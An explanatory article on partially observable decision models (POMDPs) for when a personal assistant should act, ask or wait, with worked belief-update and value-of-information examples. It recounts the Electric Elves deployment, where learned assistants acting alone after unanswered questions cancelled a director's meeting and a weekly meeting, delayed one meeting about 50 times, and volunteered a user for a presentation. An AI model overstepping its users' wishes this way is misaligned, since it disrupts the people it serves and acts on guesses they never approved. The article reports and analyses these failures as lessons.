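# Partially observable decision models for when a personal assistant should act, ask or wait

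## What does a personal assistant have to decide, and how does a model with hidden state help?

A software personal assistant follows a person's work and takes over some of it, for example by moving meetings, sending reminders, or finding a colleague to finish a task. It must repeatedly choose between acting on its own and leaving the decision to the user, usually without seeing what matters most, such as how far the work has actually progressed. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for such decisions. POMDPs came out of operations research in the 1960s, and *Exploiting Belief Bounds* (Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe, 2005) applied them to assistants that monitor people and decide at intervals whether to step in.

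Suppose a report is due on Friday and its author may be behind. The assistant sees only rough signs of progress, such as how much the draft has grown since yesterday. It can wait, ask the author how the report is going, or hand the work to a colleague. Varakantham's (2007) doctoral thesis, *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, covers almost exactly this case under the name "task management problem". The problem came from CALO, a research project that was building a software assistant.

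Waiting does no harm today, but if the author is behind, each day of waiting leaves a colleague less time to finish the report. Asking interrupts someone who may be busy writing it, and the author may not reply. An assistant whose user does not reply loses track of the work, as Gupta, Varakantham and colleagues point out in *Demonstration of Teamwork in Uncertain Domains using Hybrid BDI-POMDP Systems*. Handing the report over is the most drastic choice. The colleague may not have time for it either, and if the author was on schedule, the handover needlessly disrupts two people's work. Gupta and colleagues warn of an assistant repeatedly reassigning a task that is progressing well enough.

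So the best of the three depends on how likely the author is to be behind, how many days are left, and what the assistant could still find out before Friday. A POMDP combines these factors in one calculation.

### From a visible state to a hidden one

In the simplest case, the assistant can see exactly how far the report has got, and its decision problem can be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A problem with a deadline also needs a horizon.

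- States, $S$. A state describes everything that bears on the decision. Varakantham's small office example pairs one of five levels of progress (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%) with one of five decision points before the deadline.
- Actions, $A$. Here they are wait, ask and reassign.
- Transition probabilities, $T(s,a,s')$. This is the chance that state $s'$ comes next if the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$. The clock always moves on by one step. Progress is less regular: a user might finish two units of work in one step, or none. In the demonstration by Gupta and colleagues, one worker with an untouched task has even chances of standing at 20% or at 100% a step later.
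- Rewards, $R(s,a)$. A reward is a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. A report finished on time earns something, an interruption costs a little, and a needless handover costs more.
- Horizon. This is the number of decision steps left. The assistant's aim is the highest expected sum of rewards over those steps.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and the action. This assumption is stronger than it looks. For example, if an author who lost two days to illness tends to speed up afterwards, the state must include the illness as well as "25% done, step 2".

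Solving an MDP yields a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. When there is a deadline, the policy also depends on the number of steps left, because 50% progress on a task due Friday is fine on Monday but worrying on Thursday night.

In a POMDP the assistant gets observations instead of seeing the state directly. The model therefore adds a set of possible observations, $\Omega$, and the observation probabilities, $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of observing $o$ after taking action $a$ and arriving in state $s'$. In Varakantham's example the observations are again the five levels of progress, but they are unreliable. The assistant may read true progress of 25% as 25% or as 50%, so the errors in this example overstate progress. The hidden state can also include whether the colleagues who could take over are free, which Varakantham notes is also hard for the assistant to know.

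The observation probabilities depend on the action, which lets the model represent asking. After "wait" the assistant gets a rough reading of progress, and after "ask" it learns the exact progress if the user responds. A question differs from other actions only in these probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues count this lack of a special category for questions among the important features of the approach, because in general every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. For example, stopping to ask for directions delays a robot's arrival, and crashing at the end of a road shows it that the road is a dead end.

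The same kind of decision problem appeared in factories decades before it appeared in offices. Cassandra's *A Survey of POMDP Applications* describes machine maintenance, where the operator can keep a machine running, inspect it, or replace parts. These options correspond closely to an assistant's waiting, asking and reassigning. The operator can't see the wear inside the machine, a faulty product is only weak evidence of it, and an inspection takes the machine out of production. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a "complete and correct model" for planning, and a factory can estimate the model's probabilities from the records of many similar machines. For one author and one report, somebody has to guess those probabilities or learn them from much less data.

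### Keeping a belief instead of a best guess

Since the assistant cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. It needs these probabilities because the right action can depend on how likely the best guess is. The assistant's best guess is that the author is behind whether the chance is 51% or 99%, but it should ask a question at 51% and perhaps offer a handover at 99%.

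After each action $a$ and observation $o$, the assistant replaces its old belief $b$ by a new one, $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through one step of work. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ then gives more weight to the states in which this observation was likely. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

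In a simplified example, the hidden state is either "behind" or "on track", and the author does not switch between them during the step. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that the author is behind. Its progress sign is right 70% of the time in either state, and today it reads "behind".

- If the author is behind, the reading is correct: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- If the author is on track, the reading is an error: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
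- The overall probability of the reading is 0.42, and the new belief is 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5.

The result is 0.5 rather than 0.7 because more authors were on track to begin with, so false alarms are as frequent as correct ones. A reading of "on track" would have lowered the belief to 0.09 / 0.58, or about 0.16.

A second reading of "behind" raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.7. This update is correct only if the errors in the two readings are independent. If both readings come from a draft that the author has not saved since Tuesday, the second adds no information, and an assistant that gives it full weight becomes overconfident. The formula does not correct for this, because the model assumes that each observation depends only on the current state and the last action.

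The belief can also change without any useful observation. If the worker in the demonstration is known to be at 0%, one step later the belief is split evenly between 20% and 100%, because the work has continued.

The assistant can also update its belief about the hidden state from what the user says. *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) treats a person's statement to a robot as another observation, true with some stated probability. With that method, an assistant would give less weight to "nearly done" from a habitual optimist than from a pessimist.

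Once the assistant has updated its belief, it can discard its past readings. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a properly computed belief already contains all the information the past gives about the present state. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. The 2022 textbook chapter *Exact Belief State Planning* credits this idea to a 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström. The assistant always knows its own belief, so nothing in this MDP is hidden. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, so no table can list an action for each.

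### Plans as trees, values as lines

The calculation is possible because a fixed horizon allows only finitely many plans. With one step left, a plan is a single action. With two steps left, it is an action followed by a further action for each possible observation. A plan can be drawn as a tree, called a policy tree, with actions at the nodes and observations on the branches. One tree for the report might start with waiting. If the next reading is "behind", the assistant asks the author. If the author confirms it, the assistant reassigns the report, and otherwise it waits. Varakantham sketches part of such a tree for the office example, in which the assistant first waits, then waits again, asks or reassigns depending on the readings.

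If the true state were known, a tree's expected reward from that state would be the reward for the first action plus the expected reward of the subtree that follows the next observation, averaged over the possible next states and observations. Calculating this for every state gives a list of numbers, one per state, called the tree's value vector (many papers write "alpha vector").

The assistant does not know the state, so it averages the list using its belief. With two states, and $b$ for the probability that the author is behind, the value of plan $p$ is

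$$V_p(b) = b\,V_p(\text{behind}) + (1-b)\,V_p(\text{on track})$$

which is a straight line in $b$. It is straight because the branches of a tree depend on observations and never on the belief. The plan unfolds in the same way whatever the assistant believed at the start, so the belief only sets how much each state counts in the average.

Each plan has a line showing its value at every belief, and at any given belief the assistant should choose the plan whose line is highest. The best achievable value is therefore the upper edge of the set of lines. This edge is made of straight pieces and sags in the middle. Intuitively, Kaelbling and colleagues explain, it sags because the assistant can choose a fitting action near either end, where it is almost certain of the state, but not in the middle.

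They illustrate this with a toy problem that has become a standard example. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening a door corresponds to acting, and listening corresponds to asking. With one step left there are three plans, and $b$ now stands for the probability that the tiger is on the left.

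| Plan | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | Value at belief $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | −100 | 10 | 10 − 110$b$ |
| Open the right door | 10 | −100 | 110$b$ − 100 |
| Listen | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The two middle columns are the value vectors. The lines cross at 0.1 and 0.9. The best plan is to open the left door below 0.1, open the right door above 0.9, and listen in between. At even odds, opening a door has an expected value of −45.

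The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the horizon. By the counting formula in *Exact Belief State Planning*, with three actions, five observations and five steps, each plan is a tree of 781 nodes, and there are more than $10^{372}$ different plans. Most of them are not the best choice at any belief. In the chapter's example, a caregiver cannot observe whether a baby is hungry, only whether it is crying, and can feed it, sing to it or ignore it. There are 27 two-step plans, and only two of them are best at any belief. Discarding the rest early makes it possible to solve small problems exactly, though the computation still grows quickly with the size of the problem.

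### What a question is worth

In a POMDP, asking is one branch of a plan and is judged by the rewards expected to follow it. There is no separate rule that an assistant should ask when in doubt. The amount that asking can add to the expected reward is called the value of information. *Simple Decisions*, another chapter of the same textbook, defines it for a single decision as the expected value of choosing after seeing the answer, minus the expected value of choosing now.

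In the office case, suppose that reassigning the report is worthwhile only if the probability that the author is behind is above 0.6, and that the assistant's current belief is 0.3. Without further news, the assistant waits. One more look at the 70% progress sign would move the belief to 0.5 or 0.16. Both are below 0.6, so the assistant would still wait. The look would therefore be worth nothing if the assistant had to decide right after it. A truthful answer from the author would move the belief to 0 or 1. In three cases out of ten the answer is "behind", and the assistant reassigns a report that it would otherwise have left alone. If that reassignment is worth $g$, the question is worth 0.3$g$, and the assistant should ask only if the interruption does less harm than this.

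Asking a question can also be useful because the answer may prevent an action. At a belief of 0.8 that the author is not on track, the assistant would reassign without asking. Asking first prevents that reassignment in the two cases out of ten in which the author turns out to be on track.

The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* notes that information never has negative value in itself, because it can always be ignored. Asking is a mistake only when the burden of getting the answer, such as interrupting the user, outweighs the answer's benefit. The same section adds that an imperfect hint about something is never worth more than knowing it for certain. An assistant therefore has no reason to ask if even the best possible answer would help less than the interruption would hurt.

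With several steps left the calculation becomes harder, because a first hint may be useful only together with a second. The tiger problem shows this if the assistant can also walk away for a reward of zero. The assistant starts at even odds. After it listens once, it assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the more likely side, and opening the other door has an expected value of −6.5. It would therefore walk away whatever it heard, and listening once just loses 1. A program that evaluated its questions one at a time would never listen at all. If the assistant listens twice, the two results agree about three times in four. The probability then reaches 0.97, and opening the other door has an expected value of about 6.7. If the results disagree, the assistant walks away. After subtracting 2 for listening, the plan has an expected value of about 3.

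In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz drew similar lines for a calendar assistant, one each for doing nothing, asking and acting, and took two probability thresholds from the points where they cross. A rule based on these thresholds picks the best option for the present moment. Unlike a policy tree, it does not plan for what the assistant will learn later.

How often an assistant should ask depends heavily on how reliable the answers are. In the original tiger problem with a long horizon, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard on one side two more times than on the other. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose from two to five. An assistant with unreliable signs of progress also needs more observations before it acts, but it has a deadline and may run out of days before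 it has enough.

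## What went wrong when an assistant treated its guess about the user as fact?

From June to December 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California let software assistants run much of its office routine. The project, Electric Elves, ran almost a dozen assistants continually, each working for one person, according to the retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), *Electric Elves*. The assistants rescheduled meetings when someone was late, found speakers for the weekly research meeting, ordered lunch and tracked where everyone was.

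The assistants' most frequent and most difficult decision was whether a user would make it to a meeting on time. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, explain why both kinds of mistake are harmful. If the assistant does nothing and its user never comes, colleagues waste their time waiting. If it postpones the meeting when the user is already on the way, it disrupts everyone's schedule unnecessarily. The user usually knows the answer, but can't be interrupted for every meeting and may not reply.

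### Rules learned from users' answers

The first version learned its behaviour from its users. It followed the example of CAP, an earlier meeting-scheduling assistant, and used C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to known facts, such as where the user is or who called the meeting, and ends in an action.

Whenever a decision came up, the assistant recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should handle such decisions alone in future. It learned a decision tree for choosing actions from the answers to the first question, and another for deciding when to ask from the answers to the second. If the second tree's output was to act alone, the assistant carried out the first tree's action.

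Early tests were promising, but when the second tree called for a question, the assistant waited indefinitely for the reply. People arrived at a meeting room and waited to hear from a colleague's assistant, which was still waiting for the colleague to answer. The researchers therefore had the assistant take the action from its first tree if it got no reply within five minutes.

This repair was flawed because the assistant asked in exactly those cases where, as far as it had learned, the user did not want it to act alone. After five minutes of silence, it now acted on its guess about the user's wishes anyway. The silence is some evidence about where the user is, but it doesn't make that guess any better.

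With the limit in place, the system ran around the clock, and Scerri and colleagues list four "dramatic failures":

- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- An assistant delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give.

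The assistant mishandled the director's meeting because it had learned too broad a rule from its examples. When its question about the research meeting went unanswered for five minutes, it was forced to choose, and it chose wrongly. With the 50 delays, it applied its rule correctly every time, but never planned beyond the next delay. Each five-minute delay was a small nuisance, but 50 of them added up to about four hours. A single longer delay would have been much less annoying.

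The unwanted presentation had two causes. C4.5 had built a wrong rule from a few examples, and the assistant followed that rule when Tambe didn't answer its question in time (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002, in an earlier article also titled *Electric Elves*).

Scerri and colleagues think C4.5 might eventually have learned rules that balanced all these harms, but only from a very large amount of training data. Each training example came from a question to the user, so the assistant would have had to cause many of the interruptions it was meant to prevent. Meetings with a division director are also rare, so examples of the most serious cases would have taken the longest to collect.

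### Adding costs, lookahead and silence

The second version replaced the trees with MDPs. The meeting MDP had 2,800 states per meeting, each combining the user's location, the time relative to the meeting, the meeting's status and any reply from the user. The assistant could ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce whether its user would attend.

The reward function favoured meetings that took place, especially if the user attended. It penalised making colleagues wait and contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box on the user's screen. It also penalised moving the meeting, and effectively ruled out a fourth delay.

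Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of the resulting policy. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, the assistant asks what to do. If the user is still missing at the starting time, it waits. Five minutes later it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

This design dealt with each of the old failures. A wrongful cancellation now carried a large penalty, so the assistant asked before cancelling. One long delay scored better than a string of short ones. The model also included the chance that the user would not reply, so the assistant could plan for that, for example by delaying the meeting to give the user more time.

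Scerri and colleagues also calculated what several simple plans were worth, using rough estimates for their own office. Higher numbers are better.

| Meeting | Where the user is | Act alone at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act alone if no reply comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user takes an active part | Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small, user takes an active part | Away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 |
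| Large, user mostly listens | Office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.7 |
| Large, user mostly listens | Away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

The very large negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and their exact size means little. But they show why the original assistant, which waited indefinitely, was unworkable. A single fixed time limit was not enough either, because the benefit of asking depends heavily on the meeting and on where the user is, as the last column shows.

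The researchers also varied the model's penalties to see how the policy changed. As they raised the penalty for moving a meeting, the assistant asked in more states at first, and then in fewer. When the penalty was low, the assistant could safely decide alone. When it was very high, leaving the meeting where it was became the clear choice, and the assistant more often announced that its user would not attend.

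The same rise and fall appeared when they raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but for a more worrying reason. When the penalty was high, the assistant could not risk a slow reply, so it acted alone even though its judgement was poor.

A much simpler program was enough to choose a speaker for the research meeting. The assistants auctioned each slot, and the costs hardly changed from one auction to the next. The researchers replaced that MDP with three lines of code that gave the human team leader a chance to choose and then chose automatically. In a check against the logs of three auctions, the program closed the bidding with 26%, 20% and 23% of the time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the MDP.

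How well did the second version work? Scerri and colleagues report that after the switch the assistants never repeated any of the four catastrophic mistakes. The errors that remained were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent each other very few emails about being late, and it was only after the switch that a number of different people used the system daily. By the count of Chalupsky and colleagues, the assistants monitored 1,128 meetings in the seven months. Of these, 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. (Scerri and colleagues put the number of monitored meetings at nearly 700 for the same months, and neither article explains the difference.)

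This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after account from one group testing its own invention. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) reports that the researchers tested the system on themselves. They did not run the two versions side by side. The figure of 230 is the number of automatic changes and doesn't show how many were right.

The users also adapted, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Habits like this would make the assistants' record look better even if their decisions were no better.

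### A location taken as fact

The Elves' MDP assigned probabilities to where the user would go next and whether a reply would come, but not to where the user was now. In the general design, the assistant kept a probabilistic estimate of how its user would fulfil a role, such as arriving half an hour late. The working version for meetings replaced this estimate with the user's location, which it used as an "observable heuristic".

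The location was pieced together from the user's calendar, a GPS device outdoors, infrared signals inside the building, and computer activity, according to Chalupsky and colleagues. Sometimes this worked very well. According to USC Viterbi, Tambe went to the airport to fetch a visitor and got stuck in traffic on a day when he had a meeting. The GPS data showed that he would not make it, and his assistant had the meeting postponed without any action from him.

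Computer activity is a much weaker sign of where the user is. Someone reading a printout at their desk doesn't touch the keyboard, so an assistant that takes an idle keyboard to mean an empty office will record that person as out. The MDP then plans as if the user were away. For a large meeting, asking first is worth about twice as much as acting at once if the user is in the office, but no more than acting at once if the user is away. This is largely because the researchers expected a reply to take about an hour on a handheld device, compared with five minutes at a workstation. The sensing error therefore also removes the main reason to ask, even though asking would have revealed the error.

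An assistant that treats its best guess about the user as fact can choose differently from one that allows for being wrong. Suppose that delaying the meeting without asking has a loss of 0 if the user is out and 10 if the user is in and about to attend, while asking first has a loss of 3 if the user is out and 1 if the user is in. An assistant that takes "out" as fact calculates a loss of 0 for delaying and 3 for asking, so it delays the meeting. If it instead gives "out" a probability of 0.6, delaying has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and asking has one of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so it asks.

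With these penalties, the assistant would delay the meeting on its own only if its belief were above 0.75. But the designers would have to estimate the 0.6 separately for each user, because an idle keyboard means an empty office more often for a programmer than for someone who works from printouts.

It is hard to tell how much harm came from the assistant's lack of a belief state. In their accounts of the deployment, Scerri and colleagues and Chalupsky and colleagues don't report how often the recorded location was wrong, or how many automatic delays followed from such errors. Neither account includes a controlled comparison of MDP and POMDP assistants with real users. Varakantham and colleagues applied POMDPs to assistants in 2005, but the improvement they reported was in planning speed. The argument for hidden-state models in this setting is therefore supported by a good explanation of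 how such an assistant goes wrong, but not by a measurement of how much better users would have fared.

### Privacy

The assistants also posted their users' locations on a web page, which group members often used to find one another. But Scerri and colleagues report that users felt they had less privacy when their assistant monitored and continually posted their location. There was also concern about the security of the credit card numbers that the assistants used to order lunch.

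The researchers designed the project to study how software assistants coordinate as a team. The retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), lists privacy, social norms and when to act alone among the issues they had not anticipated. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, has since filed the article under "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

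The privacy problem remains after switching to a POMDP, because the assistant needs the same kind of data to update its belief. The switch may even make the problem worse. A POMDP can use weak evidence, so its designers have a reason to collect more of it.

An assistant that keeps a belief can cope with less data. If a user turns off GPS tracking, the assistant becomes less certain of the user's whereabouts and may have to ask more often, so the extra privacy can bring more interruptions. Designers can also calculate whether a particular sensor would ever change what the assistant does, and leave it out if not. Whichever model the assistant uses, it can reschedule a meeting without revealing its user's location, since the other attendees only need to know the new time.

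## How does the model choose between waiting, asking and reassigning a task?

After Electric Elves, Tambe's group moved from assistants that manage meetings to assistants that manage deadlines. A meeting assistant mainly needs its user's location, which sensors can often detect. Progress on a piece of writing is harder to observe, because much of it may be in the author's head or in a draft nobody else has opened. Varakantham and colleagues had deadline assistants in mind in their 2005 paper on belief bounds, and Varakantham's thesis describes the main example, the task management problem, in more detail.

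### The task management problem

The problem comes from CALO, the "Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organises". A group of users has several tasks to finish before a deadline, and some tasks depend on others. Varakantham's example is a group trying to finish a paper. Each user has an assistant that tracks the work and can reassign a task to someone else at certain points.

The small version has five levels of progress and five decision points. A reading can be one level too high unless the task is finished, in which case it is always correct. A reading of 0% can therefore come only from an untouched task, so the assistant can be certain that no work has been done. A reading of 25% may also come from an untouched task. The assistant can never be certain from a single reading that the task is finished, because a reading of 100% may come from a task with a quarter of the work still to do.

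The user's reply gives the exact progress, but asking interrupts the user, who may not reply. According to Scerri and colleagues, the assistant in the Elves' earlier model "effectively" waited when the user didn't reply to its question.

The assistant also needs to know how its user tends to work. Varakantham points out that some people make most of their progress well before a deadline and others near the end. An "instantaneous decision-maker", which looks only at the present moment, can't take this into account.

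Suppose that two users are both at 25% with three steps left, so each has three more levels to complete. One is steady and completes one level per step with probability 0.9. The other is erratic and completes either two levels or none in each step, with even odds. Their average speeds are about the same, but the steady user finishes on time with probability 0.73 and the erratic one with probability 0.5. If neither makes any progress in the next step, the steady user can no longer finish on time, while the erratic one still has a 0.25 chance. The assistant should then reassign the steady user's task but perhaps keep waiting for the erratic user, even though both have made the same progress in the same time.

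Varakantham draws part of a policy tree for the small example. The assistant begins by waiting. If the next reading is 0%, it asks the user. If it then learns that progress is still 0%, it reassigns the task, and if progress has reached 25%, it waits. If the reading after the first wait is higher than 0%, it waits again without asking.

The assistant asks just after the one reading that is never wrong because the reply arrives a step later, when the user may have started. At that point, an ordinary reading of 25% could still come from an untouched task, but a reply of 25% means that work has begun. By asking, the assistant learns about the coming step, which it needs to do to choose between reassigning and waiting.

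Varakantham adds that further actions, such as delaying the deadline, would need even more careful planning because their effects cascade. Eddy, Yel and colleagues (2026) use a POMDP for the closely related decision of when an organisation should change an announced completion date. An inaccurate date misleads people, but frequent changes erode their trust and can force them to replan.

### A two-step example

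A policy for five levels and five decision points is too large to work out by hand, so this example uses two hidden states, two steps and invented numbers. It still contains the whole trade-off between waiting, asking and reassigning. The user is either behind or on track, and $p$ is the assistant's probability that the user is behind.

- Reassigning the task costs 4 now or 5 at the next step, when the colleague has less time for it. The colleague always finishes.
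- A missed deadline costs 10. The deadline passes unmet if the user is behind and keeps the task.
- Waiting is free and brings a sign of progress that is right 70% of the time.
- Asking costs 0.5. With probability 0.8 the user answers truthfully. Otherwise the assistant learns nothing in that step.

The user's state does not change between the two steps, and a user who is behind is just as likely to answer as one who is on track.

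The choice is easiest to work out backward from the last step. At that step, leaving the task alone has an expected penalty of 10 times the current belief, and reassigning has a penalty of 5, so the assistant should reassign if its belief is above 0.5. It can then use this rule to calculate the value of each action now. An action's value is its expected penalty with a minus sign.

**Reassigning** is worth −4 at every belief.

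**Waiting** depends on whether the sign would change what the assistant does next. A "behind" reading lifts the belief above 0.5 only if $p$ is above 0.3. Below that, the assistant would leave the task alone after either reading, at an expected cost of $10p$. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it would reassign after "behind" and leave the task alone after "on track". If the user is behind, this costs 5 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, or 6.5 on average. If the user is on track, it costs 5 with probability 0.3, or 1.5 on average. Above 0.7, the assistant would reassign after either reading and pay 5. Since it always takes the cheapest of these courses,

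$$V_{\text{wait}}(p) = -\min(10p,\; 1.5 + 5p,\; 5)$$

**Asking** costs 0.5 for the interruption. If the user answers, the assistant reassigns only when the answer is "behind", which costs $5p$ on average. If there is no answer, it has to choose with its old belief and pays either $10p$ or 5. So

$$V_{\text{ask}}(p) = -0.5 - 0.8 \times 5p - 0.2 \times \min(10p,\; 5)$$

When the belief $p$ is below 0.5, asking has an expected loss of $0.5 + 6p$ and waiting has an expected loss of $10p$, so the two are equal at $p = 0.125$. Above 0.5, the expected loss of asking is $1.5 + 4p$, which equals that of reassigning at $p = 0.625$. The assistant should therefore wait when $p$ is below 0.125, ask when it is between 0.125 and 0.625, and reassign when it is above 0.625.

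| Probability that the user is behind | Wait | Ask, 80% chance of an answer | Ask, 20% chance of an answer | Reassign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −4 |
| 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −2.3 | −4 |
| 0.4 | −3.5 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4 |
| 0.6 | −4.5 | −3.9 | −5.1 | −4 |
| 0.8 | −5.0 | −4.7 | −5.3 | −4 |

In the row for 0.4, 40 of every 100 such tasks are behind. Reassigning all 100 costs 400. If the assistant waits, the sign correctly flags 28 of the 40, and handing those over costs 140. It misses the other 12, whose missed deadlines cost 120. It also wrongly flags 18 of the 60 tasks that are on track, and handing those over costs 90. The total is 350. If the assistant asks, the questions cost 50. Of the 40 users who are behind, 32 say so, and their handovers cost 160. The other 8 don't answer and miss their deadlines, which costs 80. The total is 290.

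At this belief, the plan with the lowest penalty misses eight deadlines that an immediate handover would have met. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether 10 is the right penalty for a missed deadline. Someone who finds eight missed deadlines shocking probably thinks a missed deadline is more than twice as bad as a late handover.

### What happens to the possible plans

In this example there are 13 possible plans. One is to reassign the task at once. Four begin with waiting, because the assistant can leave or reassign the task after each of two readings. Eight begin with asking, because it has the same choice after each of three possible outcomes, counting silence. Four of the 13 plans are best at some belief. The table gives the value vectors of these four and of a sensible plan that is never best.

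| Plan | Value if behind | Value if on track | Best when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then leave the task alone | −10 | 0 | below 0.125 |
| Ask, and reassign only if the answer is "behind" | −6.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 to 0.5 |
| Ask, and reassign unless the answer is "on track" | −5.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| Reassign at once | −4 | −4 | above 0.625 |
| Wait, and reassign if the sign reads "behind" | −6.5 | −1.5 | never |

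The two plans that begin with a question differ only in what the assistant does if the user doesn't answer. If the assistant's belief before asking was below 0.5, it leaves the task with the user, and if it was above 0.5, it reassigns the task. The first version of Electric Elves instead applied a single rule to every unanswered question.

The table also shows that the sign of progress is useless to this assistant. Acting on the sign is never better than asking, and it is worse by 1 if the user is on track. The assistant waits because the user is probably fine and a question isn't worth asking, not because it needs the reading. When it waits, its belief is at most 0.125, and even a "behind" reading would raise that only to 0.25, which is too low for a handover.

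### When the numbers change

With these costs, asking is never the best choice when the chance of an answer is below one in three. If the user answers only 20% of the time, an assistant that asks usually learns nothing from the interruption and misses the sign it would have got by waiting. The best policy is then to wait below $p = 0.5$ and reassign above it. The sign now matters, because between 0.3 and 0.5 the assistant waits in order to act on it.

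An assistant that had to decide immediately would compare a loss of 4 for reassigning the task with an expected loss of $10p$ for leaving it alone, and would reassign once $p$ passed 0.4. The planning assistant whose user usually answers does better by asking when $p$ is between 0.125 and 0.625. In that range, the immediate assistant leaves the task alone below 0.4 and reassigns it above 0.4. The difference is largest at 0.4, where the immediate assistant's expected loss is 4, compared with 2.9 for the planning assistant.

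If the user rarely answers, the two assistants differ only when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.5. From 0.3 to 0.4, neither reassigns the task now, but the planning assistant will reassign it if the next sign reads "behind". At $p = 0.35$, this lowers the expected cost from 3.5 to 3.25. From 0.4 to 0.5, the assistant that decides at once reassigns the task, while the planning assistant watches it for one more step, even though a handover will then cost 5 instead of 4. At $p = 0.45$, the sign reads "on track" 52% of the time, and the planning assistant then needs no handover. That saving outweighs the higher cost of a late handover and the risk that the sign is wrong.

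The difference between the two assistants grows if the penalty for a missed deadline rises from 10 to 20. The assistant that decides at once reassigns much more readily, with its switching point dropping from 0.4 to 0.2. The planning assistant with a responsive user mainly asks more often, starting at about 0.04 instead of 0.125, and still reassigns only above 0.625.

Some of the other assumptions matter less than one might expect. If an unanswered question still brought the ordinary sign of progress, the value of asking at $p = 0.4$ would improve from −2.9 to −2.8, and the switch to reassigning would move from $p = 0.625$ to $p = 0.64$. Asking would remain the best choice at some beliefs until the penalty for interrupting exceeded 1.2, more than twice the assumed value. To replace the question at $p = 0.4$, a sign of progress would have to be right more than 82% of the time.

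Supplying all these numbers is a harder problem. The example treats the 0.8 chance of an answer as known, but an assistant that uses 0.8 for a user who answers 20% of the time will keep asking and usually get no reply.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study a similar problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. Their assistant lacks one piece of information for its task, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. It can search old records for the answer, ask the person in charge, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. A question stays open until the person has time, and the assistant can withdraw it if a search succeeds first.

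Here the unsuccessful searches take the place of the progress sign. The assistant doesn't know whether the records contain the answer at all. If they contain it with probability $\pi$, and each search then finds it with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{\pi\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-\pi+\pi(1-\alpha)^k}$$

If both probabilities are one half, this chance falls from 25% to 17% after one failure and to 10% after two. The number of failures captures everything the assistant has learned from searching, so it serves as the belief. Wang and colleagues show that, once the other work is done, two thresholds on this number determine whether the assistant should search again or ask.

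They also found that an assistant with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. In their example, two equally uncertain assistants can therefore have good reason to behave differently if one of them has other work to do, whereas in the two-step example the decision to ask depends only on the belief and the costs.

Wang and colleagues use separate penalties for notifying the person and for the time spent answering. The two-step example has a single penalty of 0.5, which applies even if the user ignores the question. Splitting it can change the result. Suppose the notification penalty is 0.2 and an answer adds 0.375. With an 80% chance of an answer, the average penalty is still 0.5, so the result stays the same. With a 20% chance, the average falls to 0.275, and asking becomes the best choice again in a narrow range around $p =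 0.3$.

When several assistants share one person, each question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy based on each task's state alone is optimal. Their approximate method estimates how much the tasks in each pair interfere with each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. Like the two-step example, their model assumes that answers are correct and that the assistant knows the probabilities.

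### Actions that the user forbids

In the task management problem, the user can forbid the assistant from even considering an action in particular states. The model then gives that action a reward of minus infinity in those states. Varakantham, Maheswaran and colleagues (2007), in *Towards Efficient Computation of Quality Bounded Solutions in POMDPs*, describe such penalties as a way to "control agent autonomy".

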